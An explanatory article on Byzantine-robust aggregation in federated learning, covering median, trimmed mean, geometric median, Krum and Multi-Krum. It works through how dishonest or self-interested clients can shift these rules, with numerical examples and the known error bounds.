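# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning and its limits against self-interested participants

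## Federated learning and the Byzantine threat model

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine learning model without pooling their data. Each party, or client, computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a central server. The server combines the changes and returns the updated model to everyone. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A phone keyboard, for example, can learn to predict the next word from what its owner types while the messages stay on the phone. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since taken an interest, often because privacy law or commercial caution keeps them from sharing their records.

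The server never sees the data behind an update, so it can't directly tell whether the update is honest. Byzantine-robust aggregation methods address this by replacing the average of the updates with rules whose output stays near the honest updates even if a minority of clients sends something arbitrary. Computer scientists designed these rules to handle broken machines and attackers. Firms that train a model together are usually neither, but they may well be rivals, and rivals can have their own reasons to send false updates.

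### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, a measure of how badly the model's predictions fit the data. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d numbers that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the other way lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes many such steps, estimating the gradient for each from a sample of the data.

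In federated learning the clients share the work of estimating the gradient. Suppose that N clients hold k samples each. The server opens a round by broadcasting the current parameters x to all of them. Client i computes g_i, the average gradient at x over its own k samples, and sends the server a message m_i, which ought to equal g_i. The server averages the messages and takes a step of size γ:

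new x = x − γ · (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_N) / N

The server then broadcasts the new x, and the next round begins. If every client is honest, the average is exactly the gradient that the server would have computed from all N·k samples in one place. The scheme is attractive because an estimate from more samples is more accurate. But this depends on m_i being equal to g_i, and only client i knows whether it is. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) gives the two quantities separate symbols for this reason.

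The procedure just described is FedSGD, in which clients send gradients. Each step needs a full round of communication, which is slow over a phone connection. McMahan and colleagues proposed FedAvg to reduce the number of rounds. Each client takes several gradient steps on its own data and sends the resulting model, and the server averages the models. With a single local step, the two methods are equivalent. Client i sends x − γ·g_i, and the average of these N models is x minus γ times the average gradient, which is the FedSGD update. With more local steps, the methods are no longer equivalent, because from the second step on each client computes its gradient at a different point. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than SGD with one step per round.

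Averaging neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full dataset than either network alone when they started from the same parameters. FedAvg relies on the second case, because every client starts the round from the parameters that the server has just broadcast. The choice between the methods matters little for the problem of dishonest clients, because either way the server receives N vectors of length d, called updates, and has to combine them into one.

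### A few firms or many phones

Who the clients are matters much more. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates cross-device training, which involves up to ten billion phones or other devices, from cross-silo training, which involves between two and a hundred organisations. In the cross-device case, the server typically picks 50 to 5,000 devices for each round from those that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. It cannot address a particular device, 5 per cent or more of those chosen are expected to drop out, and each device will probably take part only once. In the cross-silo case, the server can identify each client, and nearly all of them are present in every round.

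A single bad client among thousands of phones may have little effect, whereas Avent and colleagues warn that a bad client in a cross-silo group could have an enormous one. Such a client can also try again in each round and adapt to what it has seen. But its partners know who it is, which makes contracts, fines and exclusion possible. Cross-silo clients can also be competitors, as two banks in the same city are, unlike two people who use the same keyboard app.

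### How one client captures the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single dishonest client can set the average to any vector it chooses. Their lemma covers every rule that multiplies each update by a non-zero weight and sums the results, so weighting clients by dataset size, as FedAvg does, doesn't prevent this.

The proof takes one line. Let U be the vector that the dishonest client wants, and let that client be number N. For a plain average it sends

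m_N = N·U − (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_{N−1})

When the server adds up all N messages, the honest ones cancel and N·U remains. Dividing by N leaves U.

Suppose five clients train a model with two parameters. Four honest clients send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.1) and (1.0, 2.1), which differ a little because the clients' data differ. Their average is (1, 2). The fifth client wants the model to move in exactly the opposite direction, so it wants the average of all five updates to be U = (−1, −2). It subtracts the sum of the honest updates, (4, 8), from 5U = (−5, −10) and sends the result, (−9, −18). The server then averages the five updates and gets (−1, −2), which makes the model worse even though four of the five clients were honest.

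The fifth client can hit U exactly only if it knows what the others are sending, but it can do damage without knowing this, because a message of (−9000, −18000) would outweigh any plausible honest updates.

A defence can also exploit the size of the false message. To reverse the average of N roughly equal updates, an attacker must send a message about 2N − 1 times as large as an honest one, which is nine times with five clients and 199 times with a hundred. Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server could give the culprit a weight of zero if it knew which client that was. Robust rules work without that knowledge by making an update's influence depend on where it lies among the others. For example, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, and Krum selects the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.

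### The Byzantine client

An attacker who knows that the server discards outliers will avoid sending them. Avent and colleagues point out that clients who can see the model or the honest updates can send messages similar in size and spread to the honest ones, which makes them hard to detect. The Byzantine threat model therefore assumes a very powerful attacker. The server is reliable, but at most f of the N clients are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. A Byzantine client may send any vector in any round. It knows the whole system, including the aggregation rule and the updates that honest clients are sending, and it may coordinate with the other Byzantine clients. If a client sends nothing, the server in Blanchard and colleagues' version counts the missing message as a vector of zeros.

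The model does restrict f, the number of Byzantine clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule as robust if the distance between its output and the honest average stays bounded relative to the spread of the honest updates. No rule achieves this unless f is less than half of N, the total number of clients, because if half of the clients report one thing and half report another, the server cannot tell which half is honest.

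The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing and does not imply any particular motive. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) addresses computer components that malfunction and give conflicting information to different parts of a system. It illustrates the problem with generals of the Byzantine army, camped around an enemy city, who must agree on a battle plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors.

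Treachery is part of the Byzantine generals story, but the faults engineers faced could be as ordinary as a wrong voltage. Byzantine errors appeared in endurance tests of Virginia-class submarines without anyone acting maliciously. The generals' task also differs from the server's in federated learning. The generals must agree among themselves, which requires more than two thirds of them to be loyal if messages are unsigned, while the server is trusted and decides for all participants.

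In machine learning, the term "Byzantine" still covers both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. Blanchard and colleagues name stalled processes and biased data samples as practical causes of Byzantine failure, so a hospital whose software mislabels its scans can be a Byzantine client, as can a saboteur. The strength of this threat model is that a guarantee covering every possible message from f clients holds regardless of why they sent it. Such a guarantee may also be stronger than the situation requires. Avent and colleagues treat Byzantine attacks as the worst case among attempts to degrade a trained model, and note that a defender may be able to do more against milder opponents.

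### Clients with interests of their own

Firms that want something from the model are likely examples of the milder opponent. Consider five banks that train a fraud-detection model together, an application that Avent and colleagues mention. Each bank sees only the fraud that hits its own customers, so the banks join because a model that learns from all five datasets should catch more fraud than any bank's own model would. But they also compete for customers. If bank A stops stolen cards faster than bank B does, it will gain some of B's customers, and some fraudsters will target B instead. Bank A therefore wants a good model for itself but also benefits somewhat if bank B's model is bad.

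Suppose bank A adds random noise to its update before sending it. The shared model gets worse for everybody, but bank A knows what noise it added and can correct for it in its own copy, which the other four banks cannot do. Dorner and colleagues study participants like this, who manipulate what they send but privately keep an unmanipulated model. How much noise is worth adding depends on how bank A weighs the quality of its own model against the harm to its rivals.

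Bank A is a self-interested client, which economists would call rational. It sends whatever best serves its own reward and departs from the protocol only when doing so increases that reward. It is also a competitor, because it benefits both when its own model is good and when other clients' models are bad. Not every self-interested client is a competitor. For example, a hospital with mostly elderly patients might skew its updates so that the shared model suits them better, even though it gains nothing when other hospitals' models are worse.

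Self-interested clients are in some ways easier to handle than Byzantine ones. Bank A does not want to ruin a model it plans to use, and a fine or the threat of exclusion may change its behavior. A fine cannot deter a Byzantine client, which has no preferences. But self-interested clients can also be harder to handle, because the Byzantine model requires a majority of honest clients. If competition gives bank A a reason to distort its updates, it gives the other four banks the same reason, and there may be no honest updates left for a robust rule to approximate.

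A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. Honest training is a Nash equilibrium only if each bank does best by sending its true update when it expects the other four to send theirs.

It is hard to say how often this kind of rivalry spoils real projects. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo work, three of them in finance. All of them described projects among organisations with an established relationship and a legal contract covering matters such as the training protocol, access to the model and penalties for violations. Kuo and colleagues note that these contracts add no technical defence against a false update, but they give the other parties legal recourse. The interviewees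 did worry about who benefits. Clients often have competing objectives, and those with the least or the poorest data tend to gain most from a shared model, so collaborations form mainly among organisations of similar size. However, adoption as a whole remains limited, and the organisations in these projects already trusted each other enough to start, so the interviews are weak evidence about what less trusting rivals would do.

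A contract also works only if somebody can show a breach, which is difficult when the evidence is a noisy vector computed from private data. Byzantine-robust aggregation is only a partial substitute. It protects against arbitrary behaviour, including selfish behaviour, but only from at most f clients, while all N may be selfish. It also limits the error in the shared model without removing it, so a competitor may be able to make all the profit it wants while staying within that limit.

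## Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The simplest robust rules work on one parameter at a time. For each parameter, the server lists the N values the clients sent. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each list, or the average of the two middle values if N is even. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the N − 2f that remain.

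Here is how the rules treat the five clients from the earlier example.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Client 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Client 3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Client 4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Client 5 (Byzantine) | −9 | −18 |
| Average | −1 | −2 |
| Median | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 0.93 | 1.97 |

The median happens to equal the honest average, (1, 2). The trimmed mean is slightly low because the server discarded the highest honest value along with the false one. Sending (−9000, −18000) would not have helped the fifth client, because its values would still be the lowest in each list. With five clients, discarding two values at each end leaves only the middle one, so the median is the extreme case of trimming.

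### Why the output stays among the honest values

If fewer than half of the N clients are Byzantine, the median in each coordinate lies between two honest values, whatever the Byzantine clients send. When N is odd, at least (N + 1)/2 of the values are less than or equal to the median. This is more than f, the number of Byzantine clients, so at least one of those values is honest. By the same count, at least one honest value is greater than or equal to the median. When N is even, the median is the average of the two middle values. At least one honest value is at or below the lower of the two, and at least one is at or above the upper, so the average also lies between honest values.

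The trimmed mean has the same property. Every value that survives the trim has f discarded values below it and f above it. Since at most f values are Byzantine, the surviving value and the f below it must include an honest one, as must the surviving value and the f above it. A Byzantine value can therefore survive only if it lies between honest values.

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, call this property box validity, because the output lies in the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the honest updates. The server can't compute that box without knowing who is honest. But they prove that a rule has the property exactly when each coordinate of its output always lies between the (f + 1)th smallest and the (f + 1)th largest values received for that coordinate, which the server can check.

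Box validity holds in every round and needs no assumption about the data, but it is a weaker guarantee when honest clients disagree more, because the box is as wide as the range of their values. If four honest banks report values between 0.8 and 1.2 for some parameter, a fifth bank that wants to spoil the model can shift the aggregate only slightly, but it may be able to shift it much further if their values run from −3 to 5.

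### An example with nine clients

The more Byzantine clients there are, the further they can shift the median. Suppose nine clients each report a value for one parameter, and honest values follow a normal distribution around the true gradient. The median is the fifth smallest value, and if all nine clients are honest, it is correct on average. If one client instead reports an enormous positive number, the median becomes the fifth smallest of the eight honest values, which is on average 0.15 standard deviations above the true gradient. If four clients collude to do this, the median becomes the largest of the five honest values, which is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high.

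| Byzantine clients | What the median becomes | Average shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fifth smallest of eight honest values | 0.15 |
| 2 | fifth smallest of seven | 0.35 |
| 3 | fifth smallest of six | 0.64 |
| 4 | largest of five | 1.16 |
| 5 | whatever the five choose | unlimited |

Each additional Byzantine client does more damage than the one before, because honest values are sparser further from the centre.

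Exaggeration doesn't help the attackers, because any report above the resulting median has the same effect as a report of a billion. For the same reason, the median is strategyproof in one dimension, meaning no client can bring it closer to the value that client prefers by misreporting.

With one Byzantine client, the trimmed mean that discards one value at each end moves by 0.20, slightly more than the median. The trim removes the false value and the lowest honest one, so the average of the remaining seven is too high.

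*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that what matters is the number of Byzantine clients in the current round. If a fifth of all phones are Byzantine and the server picks nine at random, at least five of them will be Byzantine in about 2 per cent of rounds. Larger samples make such rounds much rarer. In a group of banks, the same few clients take part in every round, so there is no sampling variation.

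### Error rates

The shifts in the example concern one parameter in one round. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, bounded the error of the final model when the server runs gradient descent with either rule in place of the average. They measure the error as the distance between the trained parameters and the ones that minimise the expected loss. After enough rounds, it is at most of the order of

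trimmed mean: (f/N)/√k + 1/√(kN)

median: (f/N)/√k + 1/√(kN) + 1/k

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d.

The term 1/√(kN) is the ordinary statistical error of learning from kN samples, and it would remain even if every client were honest. The term (f/N)/√k comes from the Byzantine clients. Each honest update is an average over k samples, so honest updates differ from one another by about 1/√k. Byzantine clients can shift the output by a fraction of that spread, and this fraction is roughly proportional to f/N when f/N is small. Adding samples per client reduces this term because it makes the honest updates more alike, but adding clients does not if the Byzantine share stays the same.

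The median's extra 1/k term comes from skewness, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from the mean, which the server is meant to estimate. Averaging over k samples makes a client's update more nearly normal, and hence more symmetric, but by the Berry–Esseen theorem the share of honest clients whose value falls below the true mean can still differ from one half by an amount of order 1/√k. The median can therefore be off by about 1/√k standard deviations, and since one standard deviation is itself of order 1/√k, the resulting error is of order 1/k. Trimming causes a similar bias, but that bias is proportional to the share of values trimmed, so it grows no faster than the Byzantine term.

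For example, suppose that a parameter in a phone keyboard's model has a non-zero gradient only for messages that contain a certain word, and that one message in a hundred does. A phone with 50 messages has a 60 per cent chance of holding none that contain the word. Most honest phones will therefore report exactly zero. The median will usually be zero too, even with a million honest phones, and the model will not learn the word, although it would with a plain average.

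The extra skewness term therefore matters mainly when clients have little data. With 5,000 phones, 50 of them Byzantine, and 50 samples per phone, the terms are, ignoring constants, 0.0014 for Byzantine influence, 0.002 for ordinary statistical error and 0.02 for skewness. With ten hospitals, one of them Byzantine, and 10,000 samples per hospital, they are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.0001.

Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate than (f/N)/√k + 1/√(kN). The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and the median does so when k is at least about as large as N. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that the trimmed mean is also order-optimal in its robustness coefficient, which compares a rule's distance from the honest average with the spread of the honest updates. But the server has to choose in advance how much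 to trim, whereas the median needs no estimate of f. If the server trims too little, Byzantine values can get through, and if it trims too much, the Byzantine term grows with the share trimmed rather than with f/N.

### What the rates assume

The most important assumption is that all samples, across all clients, are drawn independently from the same distribution. Without it, honest updates would differ for reasons other than sampling error, and increasing k would not remove those differences. For example, updates from a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic will differ however many scans each collects.

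The result for the median also requires gradients with bounded variance and skewness. The trimmed mean needs the stronger condition that extreme gradients become exponentially rare. The optimality result applies to strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not have such losses, and for them Yin and colleagues guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, which need not be a good model. In *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed that Byzantine clients can trap training near a saddle point, where the loss is flat but still falls in some direction, even if the server uses a robust rule. To counter this, they repeatedly add random perturbations to the parameters.

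A further condition in the theorem for the median receives less attention. It requires

f/N + √(d·ℓ/(N − f)) + 0.47·S/√k < 1/2

where S is the bound on skewness and ℓ is a logarithm that grows with the total number of samples. The middle term alone forces the number of honest clients above 4dℓ, which is normally several times the number of parameters. No group of five banks, or of a hundred, satisfies this for a model of useful size. Such a group still has box validity, but it can't appeal to the theorem for the median's error rate. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, although its bound grows in proportion to d and soon becomes too loose to be informative.

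The experiments are more encouraging than the theory on this point. Yin and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits at random among the clients. The Byzantine clients replaced each label y with 9 − y and then computed their gradients as usual, so the values they sent were moderate. With 40 clients, two of them Byzantine, a logistic regression model reached 76.8 per cent accuracy with the average, 87.2 with the median and 86.9 with the trimmed mean. Without an attack, it reached 88.0 with the average. With ten clients, one of them Byzantine, a convolutional neural network reached 77.3, 87.4 and 90.7 per cent with the same three methods in that order, compared with 94.3 without an attack.

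These results are weak evidence about the worst case because the clients were not choosing their messages to exploit the rule. Yin and colleagues also did not report the median's accuracy without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the neural network's seven-point drop in accuracy came from the false labels and how much from using a median.

### The price of working one parameter at a time

Using the median reduces accuracy even if every client is honest. With nine honest clients and normally distributed values, the variance of the median is about 1.5 times that of the average. The median of nine updates is thus about as accurate as the average of six, as if the server had discarded three clients' data. Firms that join a federation to learn from one another's data may consider this a large loss. Trimming a small share of the values loses less accuracy, but in a small group even one value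 at each end is a large share. In the four-client federation of *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), discarding one value at each end leaves only two of the four for each parameter.

Another problem grows with the number of parameters, d. In the nine-client example, one Byzantine client shifts a single parameter by 0.15 standard deviations. It can shift every parameter by that much at once, which gives a total shift of length 0.15·√d, or 150 standard deviations with a million independent parameters. Honest updates are also far from the true gradient, at a distance of about 1,000 standard deviations, but their errors point in random directions, so they differ by only about one standard deviation along the direction of the attack. A server that compared updates along that direction would easily detect a shift of 150, but a server that examines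 each parameter separately never makes that comparison.

In the 2019 analysis of saddle points, the Byzantine term with its dependence on the dimension d included is √d·(f/N)/√k for the median and d·(f/N)/√k for the trimmed mean. The corresponding term in the lower bound does not depend on d.

The output can also be a vector that is not a weighted average of the updates. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (2013) illustrates this with probability vectors, whose entries must add up to one. If three honest clients send (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), the coordinate-wise median drops the large entry from each and returns (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which adds up to one half. Each entry lies within the range of the honest values, but the vector lies outside the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

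Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) note in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* that a rule can guarantee an output inside the convex hull of the honest updates only if f is less than N/(d + 1). Demanding this would be too strict, because a model with a million parameters would need more than a million clients to tolerate one Byzantine client. It is more useful to bound how far outside the hull the output can be. Box validity allows a distance of up to √d·r from the centre of the smallest ball that contains the honest updates, where r is the ball's radius.

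### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a single vector. It is the point z that minimises the sum of the straight-line distances to all the updates:

‖m_1 − z‖ + ‖m_2 − z‖ + … + ‖m_N − z‖

The geometric median is the ordinary median when there is only one parameter, but with more parameters there is usually no formula for it, so the server has to approximate it. A common method is a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) describes in a study of small groups of hospitals. The server starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the updates, giving less weight to those further from the current guess.

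The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so an update pulls on it in proportion to its distance, whereas an update's pull on the geometric median is the same at any distance. For the five clients in the first table, the geometric median is (1.0, 2.0), and it stays there even if the fifth client sends (−9000, −18000). For the three probability vectors it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which adds up to one, as a probability vector must.

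Cambus and colleagues bound how far Byzantine clients can move it. Let c be the centre of the smallest ball around the honest updates, r its radius and D the distance from c to the geometric median. Each honest update is at least D − r from the geometric median and at most r from c. Each Byzantine update is at most D further from c than from the geometric median. Since no point has a smaller total distance than the geometric median,

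(N − f)(D − r) ≤ (N − f)·r + f·D

and therefore D ≤ 2r·(N − f)/(N − 2f). With nine clients, this is about 2.3r for one Byzantine client and 10r for four. The bound contains no factor of √d, unlike the one that follows from box validity. Even so, the geometric median can leave the convex hull of the honest updates, because Byzantine updates help to determine where it lies.

The improvement is smaller than the bound suggests, because r grows with √d when every parameter is noisy. Honest updates then lie far from the centre in all directions and most of their pull cancels out, so a Byzantine client that pulls steadily in one direction can move the result a long way before it meets much resistance. In the nine-client example with many independent parameters, one Byzantine client can move the geometric median by about 0.12·√d standard deviations, and four can move it by about 1.19·√d. Both shifts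 are close to those the same clients can cause in the coordinate-wise median.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, accordingly say that the errors of the geometric median and the two coordinate-wise rules grow with √d when the only assumption is a limit on how much gradients vary in any direction. Filtering rules avoid this growth in the Byzantine term. They find directions in which the updates vary more than honest ones should, and remove or down-weight the updates responsible. The basic version takes time proportional to d³, which is too slow for a large neural network, whereas the coordinate-wise median takes time roughly proportional to N·d. Zhu and colleagues note that faster versions of filtering could run in about the same time as the median.

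## Krum and Multi-Krum

The coordinate-wise rules build their output from pieces of different updates. Blanchard and colleagues proposed that the server instead choose one complete update sent by a client. If it chooses an honest client's update, the model takes an ordinary gradient step. Choosing well is difficult because the server does not know which clients are honest.

### A selection rule that two colluders defeat

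An obvious choice is the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. A lone client that sends (−9000, −18000) would not be chosen, because its update is far from the rest and so has a large total.

Two Byzantine clients can defeat a rule that selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others. The total squared distance from any point to the N updates equals N times its squared distance from their average, plus a term that is the same for every point, so the rule always selects the update nearest the average. One attacker can move the average wherever it likes, but an update extreme enough to do this ends up much further from the average than the honest updates are, so the rule does not select it. A second attacker can then submit the average itself, which the rule does select.

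Suppose that seven clients train a model with one parameter, and the server selects the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to the other six. Five honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.12. Two Byzantine clients want the server to select −1, so one sends −1 and the other sends −11.6, which makes the average of all seven values exactly −1. The sum for −1 is 135.1, while the smallest sum for an honest value is 157.8, so the server selects −1 and the model moves in the wrong direction.

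One remedy is for the server to examine every group of N − f updates and keep the most tightly clustered one, meaning the group with the smallest distance between its two farthest members. With seven clients, two of them attackers, there are only 21 groups, but with a hundred clients, twenty of them attackers, there are more than 10²⁰.

### How Krum chooses

Krum gets a similar effect cheaply by comparing each update only with its nearest neighbours:

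1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the N − f − 2 nearest other updates. The sum is the update's score.
3. It selects the update with the lowest score. If two clients tie, it takes the one with the lower number.

Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.

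In the seven-client example, each update has 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours. The table gives the scores for two different attacks.

| Client | Value | Score if attackers send 10.0 and 10.1 | Score if both attackers send 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Honest | 1.0 | **0.09** | 0.03 |
| Honest | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Honest | 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Honest | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attacker 1 | 10.0 or 0.9 | 149.70 | **0.02** |
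| Attacker 2 | 10.1 or 0.9 | 153.18 | **0.02** |

In the first attack, each attacker's three nearest neighbours are its partner, which is close, and two honest clients, which are more than eight units away. Krum therefore selects 1.0 rather than either attacker's update.

In the second attack, the attackers send the same plausible value, 0.9. The distance between them is zero, and the honest values 0.8 and 1.0 are each 0.1 away. Their score of 0.02 is lower than every honest score, so Krum returns 0.9, which is 0.22 below the honest mean.

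Krum favors updates that are close to one another, and colluders can make theirs identical. Sampling noise keeps honest clients' updates apart even when they have the same kind of data. The attackers could also have pushed the result in the other direction. If both send 1.49, Krum returns 1.49. The median of the seven values would stay between 1.0 and 1.2 whatever the two attackers sent.

The attackers have to choose their values precisely, which they can do because they know the honest updates. If both send 1.51 instead of 1.49, their score rises just above 0.09 and Krum selects 1.0 again. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) lists this kind of discontinuity among the reasons robust selection rules are hard to run without a central server.

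### Why the number of neighbours matters

Krum needs more than 2f + 2 clients, so seven is the minimum for two attackers. With only five clients, each update would be scored by its distance to a single neighbour, and two attackers who sent the same value would both score zero, however large the value.

The proof shows that the distances between honest updates limit the score of every honest update, even if some of its neighbours are Byzantine. Of the N − 1 other updates, N − f − 2 are its neighbours and f + 1 are not. Since at most f clients are Byzantine, at least one of those non-neighbours is honest, and it is at least as far away as any neighbour. Every neighbour, Byzantine or not, is therefore no further away than some honest update.

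Krum can select a Byzantine update, but only one that lies close to honest updates. The selected update's score is no higher than any honest score, so the same distances limit it too. At least N − 2f − 2 of its neighbours are honest, which is at least one when N exceeds 2f + 2, and the low score means that it lies close to them.

Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a weaker condition would suffice. Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour, for a total of N − f − 1, and prove that this version is robust whenever f is less than half of N. The extra neighbour helps because an attacker has only f − 1 accomplices and can no longer fill its whole neighbourhood with them. In the first attack of the example, this version picks 1.1 instead of 1.0.

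Krum's running time is on the order of N²·(d + log N), and most of it is spent computing the distances between pairs of updates. There are 21 pairs with seven clients and 4,950 with a hundred. The time grows linearly with d, whereas an earlier method for reaching agreement on vectors took on the order of N^d, which is impractical for any neural network. Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, part of a widely available framework for federated learning, computes all the distances from the lengths of the updates and one matrix product. It uses N − f − 2 neighbours, and the server operator has to supply f.

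### What Blanchard and colleagues proved

Being near an honest update is useful only if honest updates are near the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues made this requirement precise by defining (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient, and let the honest updates be independent random estimates of g that are correct on average. Let F be the rule's output when f clients send arbitrary vectors, which may depend on the honest updates. The rule is resilient if it meets two conditions for some angle α between 0 and 90 degrees.

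The first concerns direction:

E[F] · g ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0

Here E[F] is the average output over the randomness in the clients' samples. The dot is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way. The condition holds whenever E[F] is within sin α·‖g‖ of g. A step in the opposite direction to such an output lowers the loss on average, although the loss may rise in a particular round.

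The second condition requires the averages of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴ to stay within limits set by the corresponding averages for an honest update. Without it, a rule's output could point the right way on average but occasionally be so large that it ruined the model.

Krum satisfies the definition if N is greater than 2f + 2 and

η·√d·σ < ‖g‖

where σ is the typical noise in one parameter of an honest update, so that √d·σ is the typical length of the noise in the whole update. The factor η depends only on the numbers of clients:

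η² = 2·( N − f + [f·(N − f − 2) + f²·(N − f − 1)] / (N − 2f − 2) )

With seven clients, η is about 4.2 for one attacker and 7.3 for two. With two attackers, the true gradient has to be more than seven times as long as the noise in an honest update.

The factor also grows with N, roughly as √N if f is fixed and in proportion to N if f is a fixed share of N. Recruiting more honest clients therefore makes the guarantee harder to obtain, partly because Krum uses only one update however many it receives, so extra clients don't average out any noise. The proof is also crude, because it adds up a separate error term for every client that Krum might select. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would suffice.

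### When the noise exceeds the gradient

Clients can reduce the noise by averaging gradients over more samples, since σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√k for k samples. If the noise in a single-sample gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient, and two of seven clients are attackers, each honest client needs more than η²·10² = 5,400 samples per round to meet the condition.

That may be feasible early in training. But training shrinks the gradient, usually without shrinking the noise. When the gradient has fallen to a tenth of its original length, the same clients need 540,000 samples each. As the gradient approaches zero near a minimum, the number of samples needed grows without limit.

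The convergence theorem of Blanchard and colleagues assumes that the noise condition holds everywhere, which would require the noise to vanish wherever the gradient does. They interpret the result more cautiously, as showing that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat" and the gradient's norm is at most η·√d·σ. Inside that region, Byzantine clients can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice. Krum could thus protect a group of banks while their model is still poor, but not during the final improvements.

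High dimension causes a separate difficulty when only some parameters contribute to the gradient, because all of them add noise. If the gradient were spread evenly over all d parameters, its length would grow with √d, as the noise does, and the condition would be no harder to meet for a large model than for a small one. But suppose a model has a million parameters and only 10,000 of them have a gradient noticeably different from zero in a given round. With seven clients and two attackers, the gradient in each of those 10,000 parameters would have to be about 73 times its noise.

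*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) checked the condition by measuring the ratio of noise to gradient over the first 100 training steps, at several batch sizes, and comparing it with Multi-Krum's limit. It notes that a larger f makes the limit stricter and that an adversary can break the guarantee when the ratio exceeds the limit. The first 100 steps are a lenient test because the gradient usually shrinks later.

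*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that the literature offered no necessary condition to test instead. Krum may therefore still work when the condition is not met, but the outcome depends on the attack and the data, so a federation has to rely on experiments rather than the theorem.

### Multi-Krum

Even without attackers, a server running Krum on seven updates discards six of them. In a large model, the remaining update is about as noisy as any other, so the clients lose most of the benefit of pooling their data in that round.

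Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages the m updates with the lowest ones. With m = 1 it is Krum, and with m = N it is the plain average. In the first attack of the example, Multi-Krum with m = 3 selects 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and returns 1.1. With m = 5, which is N − f, it selects all the honest clients and returns their mean, 1.12. With m = 6 it must include an attacker, and the result rises to 2.6.

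Averaging helps less when both attackers send 0.9. With m = 3, Multi-Krum averages their two values with the honest 1.0 and returns 0.93. With m = 5, it still includes both attackers' values and returns 0.94. Both results are closer to 1.12 than Krum's 0.9.

Blanchard and colleagues proved a result for a slower variant of Multi-Krum that runs Krum, removes the selected update and repeats. They left the version that scores the updates only once as an open problem. The *Supplementary proofs* for AggregaThor, a robust training system, claimed in 2019 to solve this problem for m up to N − f − 2. They argued that each of the m selected updates points in an acceptable direction, so their average does too. But the proof treats the highest-scoring of the m as if its score were no higher than any honest client's, which is guaranteed only for the lowest-scoring one. Bareilles and colleagues describe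 their 2026 proof as the first that Multi-Krum is robust. It uses the robustness coefficient instead of the older definition, and their upper bound for Multi-Krum is never worse than the one for Krum.

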